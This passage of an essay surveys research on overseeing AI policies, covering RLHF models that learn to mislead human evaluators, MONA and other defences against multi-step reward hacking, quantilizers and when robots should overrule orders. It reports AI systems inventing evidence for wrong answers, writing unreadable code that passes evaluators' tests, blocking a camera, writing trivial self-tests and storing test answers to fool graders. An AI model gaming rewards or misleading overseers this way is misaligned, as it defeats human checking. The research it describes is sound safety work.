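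An earlier study suggests that professional Go players learned little from seeing an AI's moves alone. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Their play barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could study only its games. It improved markedly after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out. Leela Zero showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and the predicted continuation. Players doing compulsory military service, who had little access to such programs, showed no clear improvement. They also played at most one tournament a month, so lack of practice may explain part of the difference.

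The 2021 paper concludes that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not just from its actions. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts this, because the amateurs he observed online mostly used the software to find their worst mistakes. He suspects that free programs helped by giving players a great many examples. A stronger amateur replied to the essay that when the program recommends a move that seems to have an easy answer, a player can also enter that answer and see how the program refutes it. Unlike someone reading a list of reasons, the player chooses the objection, and the program responds with moves on the board.

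### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In chess and Go, a bad move loses games however well someone argues for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which people had to judge an answer in a few minutes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. One small language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

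For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people checking such programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests. New evaluators then judged answers from before and after this training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
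|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. On the stories, the trained model invented better evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. On the programming problems, the trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program satisfied its evaluator but passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but evaluators could easily see that it was wrong.

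These error rates determine how much an expert's change of mind is worth. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted).

Suppose half of the answers are right, and people accept 80 percent of those. If they also accept 41.0 percent of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 66 percent of the time. If they accept 65.1 percent of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is right only 55 percent of the time, so their approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

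Later work found serious problems with the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it had cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened story lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. The language model could therefore do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

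Chandna and colleagues then retrained a newer model on full stories with the general reward, and its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model did little better than chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only this set-up, not the study with human evaluators. In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team defended withholding the story from the reward model, since real supervisors often have no time to check a long document.

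The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. But the figures for human evaluators show what can happen when a system that cannot know the answer is rewarded by a judge who cannot check it. An overseer given a polished rationale but not the underlying data is in much the same position as that judge. Time pressure makes checking even harder, because although the human evaluators had the full story, at 250 words a minute they could have read only about a fifth of it in the three minutes allowed.

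### Doctors who saw explained doses

Doctors can check a recommendation against their own knowledge, so they should be harder to mislead. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to test how intensive-care doctors responded to the AI Clinician's doses. In each scenario, they saw either no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. The explanation showed which patient variables had mattered most, the kind of ranking that the AI Clinician's developers and critics had disagreed about. Seeing the AI's dose changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation had no further effect. How useful doctors found the explanations did not predict whether the explanations influenced them.

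In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors treated six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward. They prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or deliberately unsafe, and could then revise their doses. They changed the doses in 105 of 228 trials (46 percent). They rejected most of the unsafe recommendations and accepted most of the safe ones.

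The explanations seem to have contributed little to this. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* recorded where doctors looked during such simulations. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. Other doctors who tried the cases beforehand had agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels, so most of the dangerous doses were probably recognisable without an explanation. Doctors would probably also have rejected a dose that looked just as wrong but was actually a discovery.

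*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* looked at harder cases, in which the AI's advice was often poor. In the study, 228 US critical-care physicians each made six treatment decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time; they would have done so 31.8 percent of the time if they had always followed the advice. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment only 42.9 percent of the time. The doctors were good at correcting weak advice, and a simple recommendation gave them enough information to do so.

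### Theories about the stock market

Demanding a proper theory instead of a quick explanation might not help an overseer judge whether a policy is right. In finance, many published predictors of share returns come with a theory of why they should work, but the predictors that Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann mined without any theory held up about as well in later data as the published ones.

The three also sorted the published predictors by the kind of explanation the original papers gave. Predictors based on theories of risk or market equilibrium did no better than the mined ones. Only published predictors from papers that took no position on the cause showed signs of doing better. A fund that insisted on a rationale would therefore have rejected many predictors about as good as those it accepted.

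One likely reason is that researchers often know the pattern before they settle on a theory. If companies that invest heavily earn low returns, researchers can argue that investors were too optimistic about them, and if they earn high returns, that the companies are risky and investors want compensation. A theory that could have accommodated either result adds little to the result itself. Theory can still be useful in finance, and especially in engineering, where people can test a theory on many things besides the pattern that inspired it.

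### Explanations that can fail a test

An explanation provides much stronger evidence when it predicts something that nobody has yet checked. Suppose it predicts a result that would occur 90 percent of the time if it were right and 30 percent of the time if it were wrong. Finding that result triples the odds that the explanation is right. In the story task, using the same invented 80 percent approval rate for right answers, an evaluator's approval after training multiplied the odds by only 1.2.

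FunSearch, the system that found the record cap set of 512 points, shows how this can work because it produces programs that people can read. Mathematicians build very large cap sets from smaller structures called *admissible sets*. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a program that had found a good admissible set with 12 coordinates, and noticed that the set stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within each of four groups of three. They had not asked for this symmetry, but they then searched only for sets that had it, which made a problem with 24 coordinates manageable. This search raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2202. If the symmetry had been an accident of one program, the narrower search would probably have found nothing useful.

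The explanation of one of AlphaZero's chess plans also includes a claim that a player can test. AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then brought the bishop back to e3. The grandmaster had wanted to play it to e3 straight away, so AlphaZero's move looked like a detour. Schut and colleagues explain that the advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. They add that White would be losing if the pawn had stayed on h7. Anyone with a chess program can check this by putting the pawn back on that square.

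A successful prediction supports the part of the explanation it follows from, which may not be the part that matters most. Someone could defend the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid by saying that surplus fluid collects in the lungs. If so, patients given less fluid should have less pulmonary oedema, and in the ARISE FLUIDS trial they did, but they did not spend more days alive and out of hospital. The mechanism was probably real, but it did not produce the large benefit that the AI Clinician's developers had estimated.

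### Insights without a short explanation

If a good explanation can support a policy, the lack of one might seem to count against it. Move 37 is a useful case. Someone who had never played Go offered $50 online, or up to $100 for an excellent answer, for a written explanation of the move that a beginner could understand with at most eight hours of study. One player replied that people could only offer after-the-fact stories. David Wu, KataGo's developer, thought the move probably couldn't be explained in words in any practical way.

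Wu also disagreed that AlphaGo's enormous search is the only explanation for the move. The sequences that follow it are fairly simple. The hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will be good 50 to 100 moves later, which no search can work out completely. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search, compared with the 1 in 10,000 reported for AlphaGo. Wu added that strong programs rate some other moves about equally highly, so it was not the only good move.

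People can acquire this kind of judgement without a short explanation. Silver, in the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, said that Go players now consider the move reasonable. The chess grandmasters also improved by studying examples, though one still called a plan "not natural" after seeing it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a possible reason in another strong chess network. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65 percent in deeper layers. Those layers may still contain the ideas in a form the researchers' method could not detect.

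Some policies may have no short explanation because their advantage comes from many small exceptions. A rule such as "give everyone 10 percent less fluid" fits in a sentence, but a policy that gains a little in each of 750 patient states, for a different reason each time, may need an explanation almost as long as its table of doses. The fluid trials suggested that most of the AI Clinician's estimated benefit would have to come from such case-by-case differences. A one-sentence reason for its advice could therefore account for only a small part of that benefit, and an overseer given such a reason should ask which of the 750 recommendations could have been predicted from it.

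## Should a policy be confined to plans its overseers understand?

A policy's best recommendations may have no explanation that people can follow, so developers could let it learn only plans that make sense to people in advance. Such a policy would probably never have found move 37, but it would also have fewer ways to exploit a faulty reward. Other methods keep a policy close to what experts already do, whether or not anyone can explain it. All of these methods give up some discoveries in exchange for safety.

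### Hacking that takes several steps

Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking *multi-step* when an undesired plan earns a high return and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In one of their simulations, the designers want an agent to push one box into a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes in, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn two points by first blocking the camera with a box. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, and pushing boxes into the hole is the agent's job, so an overseer who judges each step separately may not notice the cheating.

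Long plans are also harder to check because there are so many of them. With the AI Clinician's 25 possible actions, 18 four-hour steps allow about 10²⁵ courses of treatment. Early actions can interfere with how people or sensors judge later ones, as blocking the camera does. A long plan may lead to situations that no expert has seen and that the reward's designers didn't consider. If the predicted gain comes only at the end, an overseer has to rely on an estimate until then, usually with few past records that follow the whole plan.

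### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation s to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later ones. Myopic, or short-sighted, training sets γ to zero, which leaves only r(s, a). A myopic agent has no reason to block the camera, because that earns nothing at the time, but it also has no reason to walk towards a box several steps away. MONA therefore adds a second term:

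r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A is the overseer's *approval*, a judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look promising to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a later payoff that the overseer did not foresee, so the method can work even if the overseer would never have recognised the hack.

The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action leads to. If approval rose whenever a plan turned out to score well, it would credit the earlier action with the later rewards, and the policy would again be rewarded for blocking the camera. An overseer who ran every plan to the end and passed on the final reward would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

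Farquhar and colleagues say that one of the safest options is to approve an action only if it would help the overseers finish the task themselves. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action looks if the agent carries on, since people can judge many plans they could not have devised. Using a prediction market to forecast that usefulness is riskier, because traders might foresee that a hack will score well and raise the approval without mentioning the hack. In an experiment with loan applications, a language model with ordinary training learned to hint at applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. Hacking returned under MONA when approval depended on the loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model.

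### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The most realistic experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on simple programming problems, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another copy of the model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy then wrote a program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. Better tests, which the model never saw, served as a held-out measure.

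Both training methods used the same scores. Under ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests, so training favored easy tests. After about 500 training steps, an agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it. Over ten runs with each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

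The experiment was partly artificial, since the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer. Without this instruction, it solved such problems too well to improve much.

The camera simulation runs on a four-by-four grid for at most 50 steps. The agent loses 0.01 points per step. It earns 0.95 if it takes 5 steps to push one box into the hole, and 1.85 if it takes 15 steps to block the camera and push in both boxes. The designers' own score subtracts a point for the second box, so the longer plan scores −0.15 on it.

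For approval, the researchers used the expected score of a policy that already did the task properly. An agent that looked only one step ahead then pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors the researchers could find a planning distance at which it did the task without hacking. In another version, the agent started out always blocking the camera, and retraining with MONA got it to do the task properly.

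Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures from the team's released data for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. These results show that the method works when the approval is almost perfect, but real overseers do not start with a policy that already solves the task.

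Heath therefore tried approval from a simple statistical model that had learned to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so it is unclear whether imperfect approval would remain safe if the agent were trained long enough to become competent.

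### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. It could also learn to persuade the overseer that a bad action is promising, much as Wen and colleagues' language model learned to defend wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They do not guarantee that MONA prevents longer hacks, because an agent may take the first step for other reasons.

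The method also loses good strategies that people cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to find with MONA, because its benefits surprised human experts. But they prove that MONA can improve on experts. If the approval for an action is the return an expert would go on to earn after it, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. Training with this approval amounts to one round of the AI Clinician's policy iteration.

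In the same proof, such approval values each action as if an expert would make all the later decisions, so it leaves out benefits that depend on a follow-up the expert would not find. A Go move that needs AlphaGo's judgement 50 moves later would be rated no higher than if a human were playing the rest of the game. The guarantee also covers only the specified reward, so if that reward leaves out something important, the policy could still do worse than the expert on the true objective.

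In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward. That advice looks weaker now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes while reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader. But one of its main examples is storing the answers to automated tests, which an agent can do in a single step, so MONA alone would not solve the problem.

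### A penalty for leaving familiar ground

An overseer can also limit how far a policy moves from existing practice, without having to judge each action. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, and their method relies on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. Since this correlation may fail in unfamiliar situations, they penalise a policy for entering them.

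They measure the distance by *chi-squared divergence*, written χ². For each combination of situation and action, divide the share of time that the new policy spends on it by the base policy's share. Then average these ratios over the new policy's time and subtract 1. If drivers spend 10 percent of their time in the fast lane and a new policy spends 20 percent there, with nothing else changed, then

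χ² = 0.2 × (0.2 / 0.1) + 0.8 × (0.8 / 0.9) − 1 = 0.11.

If the new policy spends half its time in the fast lane, χ² is 1.78. If it does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. Going from 10 to 20 percent in the fast lane makes the square root 0.2, so a proxy gain of 0.3 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. Going to 50 percent makes the square root 0.8, and the same proxy gain then does not guarantee any true gain, though the policy might still be better.

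The formula also explains why Go players could safely let AlphaGo depart so far from human practice. If we treat move 37 as a single decision that people make once in 10,000 times, a policy that always makes it has a χ² of 9,999. With r at 0.8, the calculated gain would have to exceed 60 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain, and even with r at 0.99 it would have to exceed 14. But the reward in Go is exactly right, so r is 1 and the square root is zero however strange the move. For most other tasks, an overseer has to estimate r, for example by asking people to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour.

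The penalty needs to cover situations as well as actions. In a diabetes simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual each time acted much like the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing actions alone does little to discourage this kind of slow, multi-step harm.

The table gives the true reward in three simulations, with higher numbers better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

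| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, penalty on actions | Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In all three simulations, the broader penalty turned a large loss into an improvement on the base policy. It achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only 11 percent in the epidemic simulation, where the best variant that Laidlaw and colleagues tried achieved 21 percent. The good epidemic policies were apparently too far from the base policy for the method to reach. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which an overseer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble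 finding.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the same difficulty with practical defences in general. Keeping a policy near a safe reference suppresses hacking but also hinders real improvement.

### Choosing at random from the better human actions

A *quantilizer* limits unusual behaviour more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as how often people would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and chooses at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what people do. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that people ever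 take.

If people take an action with probability D(a), a quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a) / q. Multiplying by each action's hidden harm and adding up the results gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1 / q) × people's expected harm.

The designer only needs to know that people rarely cause the harm, not what the harm is. In the sepsis records, doctors had given one aggressive treatment 6 times out of 632 in a particular patient state. The AI Clinician's only limit of this kind was to ignore outcomes seen fewer than five times, and it would always recommend the treatment in that state. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most 9.5 percent of the time.

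A smaller q raises the expected score but weakens the protection. Suppose people score 7 on average and cause hidden harm worth 0.1. If the top-scoring tenth of their actions averages 10, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed at least 10 − 0.1 / 0.1 = 9 after harm. If the top hundredth averages 12, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is guaranteed only 12 − 0.1 / 0.01 = 2. People get 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, so q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee of the three.

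This calculation assumes that the score can miss harm but not large benefits. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If hidden harm has a known limit but hidden benefits do not, either imitating people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantilizer suits tasks where doing modestly better than people is enough, and where people's behaviour already avoids the dangers missing from the score.

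Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, and they beat a score-maximising agent in all of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied. The agents had to learn human behaviour from limited examples, and the guarantee does not cover the errors this introduces.

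### What a quantilizer would have done with move 37

Google estimated that a human would play move 37 once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer over human play with q = 0.01 would play it at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1 percent of the time. If the move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, and the quantilizer otherwise plays a conventional move that wins 50 percent of the time, its average chance of winning is at most 50.05 percent, which is a hundredth of the possible gain. To play the move every time, it would need q = 0.0001, which would raise the limit on hidden harm to 10,000 times the human level.

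Plans with several unusual moves are even less likely to be chosen. If people play each of two moves once in 10,000 times, independently, they play both once in 100 million games. A quantilizer that chooses among whole games with q = 0.01 would play both at most once in a million games. If it chooses separately at every move, it finds such combinations more often but loses its protection against harmful ones. Over three moves, it could follow a harmful sequence 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as often as people do.

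This helps to explain why, according to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and finds that calculating the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But faster calculation does not help with the underlying problem, because a plan of many unusual steps is extremely rare in human behaviour whether it is brilliant or disastrous.

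### When the lost discoveries cost more

Suppose an unfamiliar plan has probability p of being a discovery worth G, and otherwise does harm H. Forbidding it is better on average when p is below H / (G + H). If the possible gain and harm are equal, the overseer should forbid the plan unless it is more likely than not to be a discovery. If the harm would be 19 times the gain, the plan has to be at least 95 percent likely to be a discovery.

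The case against confinement is strong in Go because a bad move loses at most one game, the reward is exact, and anyone can replay the position to see whether the move works. Confining AlphaGo to moves its makers understood would have made it weaker without protecting anyone. The same reasoning applies to FunSearch's record cap set, which is just as easy to check.

The answer is less one-sided in medicine, because existing practice does harm too. In the AI Clinician's second database, 16.4 percent of patients died in hospital. A policy that really halved this would save about 8 lives per 100 patients, and forbidding it because nobody understood it would lose those lives. If a mistaken policy would kill one extra patient per 100, it would be worth using at any probability of success above one in nine. That threshold would rise to one half if a mistaken policy would kill eight.

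An overseer cannot infer this probability from the policy's estimated advantage, because selection tends to inflate that estimate. In the sepsis case, the later trials of restricted fluid found no significant benefit on average, so confinement is unlikely to have caused anything like 8 extra deaths per 100 patients. The argument for confinement is strongest for policies of this kind, where plans are long, the reward is doubtful, the potential harm is serious and the result cannot be checked quickly.

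Confinement need not be permanent, because the experts' understanding can change. If Go players who had studied AlphaGo began to make a move like move 37 in 5 percent of suitable positions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make it up to half the time. Someone has to try the move before others can learn from it, but in Go even a strict quantilizer could do that. With q = 0.01, it could play move 37 about 100 times in 10,000 practice games from the same position, often enough for a player to notice that the move was winning. Getting as many examples in a hospital would mean trying an unfamiliar treatment on 100 patients.

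## What should an overseer do while the question is open?

An overseer who can't yet dismiss or trust a strange policy has to decide how much weight to give the experts' objection and how to learn more at an acceptable risk. Experts may avoid an action out of habit, to keep a safety margin, or because it breaks a constraint the reward omits. The right response depends on the reason, so the overseer should find out which one applies before running a trial.

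### What the experts' caution may mean

The poker players who avoided very large bets were following a habit. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat each of them and won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand overall (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Its total winnings were about 17,600 big blinds, too many to put down to luck. The professionals lost even though the researchers gave them a log of the program's cards at the end of each day.

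The players associated these "overbets" with bad play partly because of who was making them, a form of confounding much like the one in hospital records. An overbet works only if a player makes it with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs, because opponents soon learn what an unbalanced bet means. Libratus learned its mixtures by playing against itself, without using any human games. It tracked each action's *regret*, meaning how much more the action would have earned than the program's current mixture, and chose actions with high regret more often. An overseer could have exposed the weakness of the players' objection by asking whether they had ever seen anyone overbet well.

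Markus Zijlstra's objection to Diplodocus's opening as Germany was different. He suspected that the opening would raise his average score at Diplomacy, but he still avoided it. He told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players learn to hang back, see who seems friendly and then join that player, which gives more consistent results. He has adopted a milder version of the program's style. When attacked, for instance, he now pushes into easily defended areas such as Scandinavia instead of putting his home territory first.

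The evidence for the riskier style is good but not conclusive. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 200 games involving 62 human players, with one program facing six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points over 50 games each, with a standard error of 4. Seven equal players would average 14 percent. The highest-rated human averaged 25 percent over 13 games, so the researchers do not claim that the program is better than the best people. The results also reflect the program's play as a whole, not the German opening in particular.

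The scoring rule itself encouraged risk. Each player's score was the square of the number of supply centres they held, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. A player who always finishes with 6 of the 34 centres, against two rivals with 14 each, scores 8 percent. A player who finishes half their games with 12 centres, against two rivals with 11 each, and the other half with none still averages 6 centres but has an average score of 19 percent. For someone whose true objective is to finish every game respectably, the rule misspecifies the reward.

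The fusion physicists objected to their controller because of an unstated constraint, wear on the machine. A high score doesn't resolve this kind of objection, which should stand until someone adds the missing constraint to the reward or removes the disputed action.

Experts can't always say which kind of objection they have, so the overseer can ask what would go wrong, how often, and who would bear the loss. A specific answer gives the overseer something to test. An expert who has no answer may still be right, since much skill is hard to put into words, but the overseer then has less reason to defer to the objection.

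### When to give up a safety margin

Maximising the average makes sense when the same gamble comes up many times and no single loss matters much. A safety margin that lowers the average is then wasteful. In the version of poker that Libratus played, for example, both players start every hand with $20,000, even if one of them lost everything on the previous hand.

This changes when one loss can end the series. Suppose a cautious policy earns 1 point per round, while a bold one earns 1.5 but has a 1 percent chance in each round of earning nothing and ending the series. The bold policy averages 1.485 points in the first round, and its average total stays ahead for 85 rounds. Over 200 rounds, however, it averages only 129 points against the cautious policy's 200, because its series has usually ended by then. A developer who trains on short simulations would choose the bold policy and miss the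 problem.

A hospital treats thousands of patients, but its losses average out like the poker player's only if they are independent. Unlike one doctor's mistaken idea, which harms only that doctor's patients, a fault in a policy used by 100 hospitals harms patients in all of them until someone notices. The case for a margin is therefore stronger for a widely used policy than for one doctor making the same decision, at least until there is a reliable way to detect the harm and stop.

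### When it pays to overrule an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a machine would do better to overrule the person instructing it. In the paper's model, a person knows what they want and gives a robot an order at every step. The person sometimes makes mistakes, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The chance of ordering action a is proportional to exp(Q(a) / β), where Q is the action's value to the person and a higher β means more mistakes. The robot does not know the person's preferences. It can obey each order, or it can infer the preferences from all the orders so far and do whatever seems best.

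If a robot's model of a person is right, acting on its best inference about what the person wants does at least as well on average as obeying orders, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. Suppose a doctor gives 100 orders, and 20 of them are slips that each lose one point. A robot that has worked out the doctor's aims can ignore the slips and score 20 points more than one that obeys every order.

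The advantage can reverse if the model leaves something out. The 20 orders may have been deliberate exceptions for patients with fluid in their lungs, a condition the program's records do not show. In that case, the program would do harm by ignoring them. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

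Early disobedience can reveal that a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something. Suppose a robot can take three routes, which last 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and its model includes only time. The person orders the 10-minute route. Someone who wants speed would choose 5 minutes, and someone who wants delay would choose 15, so no preference about time alone makes the 10-minute route the best choice. The robot would disobey, but the order shows that the person cares about something else, such as avoiding a wet floor.

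Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would then have carried the order out. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this protected robots with missing features and did not hurt the others' performance after the trial period.

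An overseer can compare a policy with experts on routine cases where the experts agree. Frequent disagreement there suggests that the reward or the records lack something. The AI Clinician would have failed this check, since it often recommended a vasopressor where doctors usually gave none. The check can mislead if the experts all share a bad habit, and it cannot detect a missing feature that doesn't affect routine cases. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should for now "err on the side of obedience".

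### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and rely on it only in situations like the ones the designer had in mind. In the paper's main example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

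The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they tested them:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × R).

R is the return that a robot following the stated reward would earn on the test maps, measured by the intended reward. A higher β means a more careful designer. The robot can use Bayes' rule to infer which intended rewards are consistent with the stated one. A penalty of 100 for lava, no penalty and a bonus of 100 would all have led to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so all three remain possible.

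The robot then picks the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, a detour takes 9 steps, and each step loses a point. A robot that takes the reward literally chooses the direct route. If the lava could lose another 100 points, the worst case is −105 for the direct route and −9 for the detour, so the cautious robot takes the detour. In the experiments, robots that used this method entered lava less often than literal ones, even when they had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The classifier could label lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. For the cautious robots, it made the possible rewards harder to infer, because the reward no longer depended linearly on the sensor readings.

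The same reasoning applies to the fusion experiment. If engineers never use the auxiliary coils in a way that strains the machine, a reward that ignores strain leads to the same behaviour in ordinary operation as one that penalises it heavily. The reward was therefore no help in judging the new strategy, and someone had to ask the physicists.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar "giant pot of gold" as well as the lava. They expect the method to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these as evidence about the true reward. For sepsis, that could mean one reward for patients expected to recover and another for those who have chosen comfort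 care. None of these approaches helps if the true reward is not among the candidates in the program.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose an overseer has heard the experts' objection and puts the odds that a policy is an insight at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The policy then passes two tests. The first passes 80 percent of insights and 20 percent of other policies, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4, the test's *likelihood ratio*. The second passes 90 percent of insights and 30 percent of other policies, for a ratio of 3. If the tests are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

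How confident an overseer should be before adopting the policy depends on the stakes. If the loss from adopting a bad policy is four times the gain from adopting a good one, adoption is better than rejection only when the probability that the policy is good is above 4 / (1 + 4) = 80 percent. At 75 percent, adoption would lose 0.25 units on average, where one unit is the gain from a good policy.

The calculation goes wrong if the tests share a weakness. The same trick may fool two AI judges, or two evaluation methods may rely on the same incomplete records. In that case, the overseer should estimate the second likelihood ratio only from policies that passed the first test. If 60 percent of the bad policies that pass the first test also pass the second, instead of 30 percent, the second ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. The table follows 1,000 such policies.

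| Stage | Insights remaining | Other policies remaining | Chance of an insight |
|---|---|---|---|
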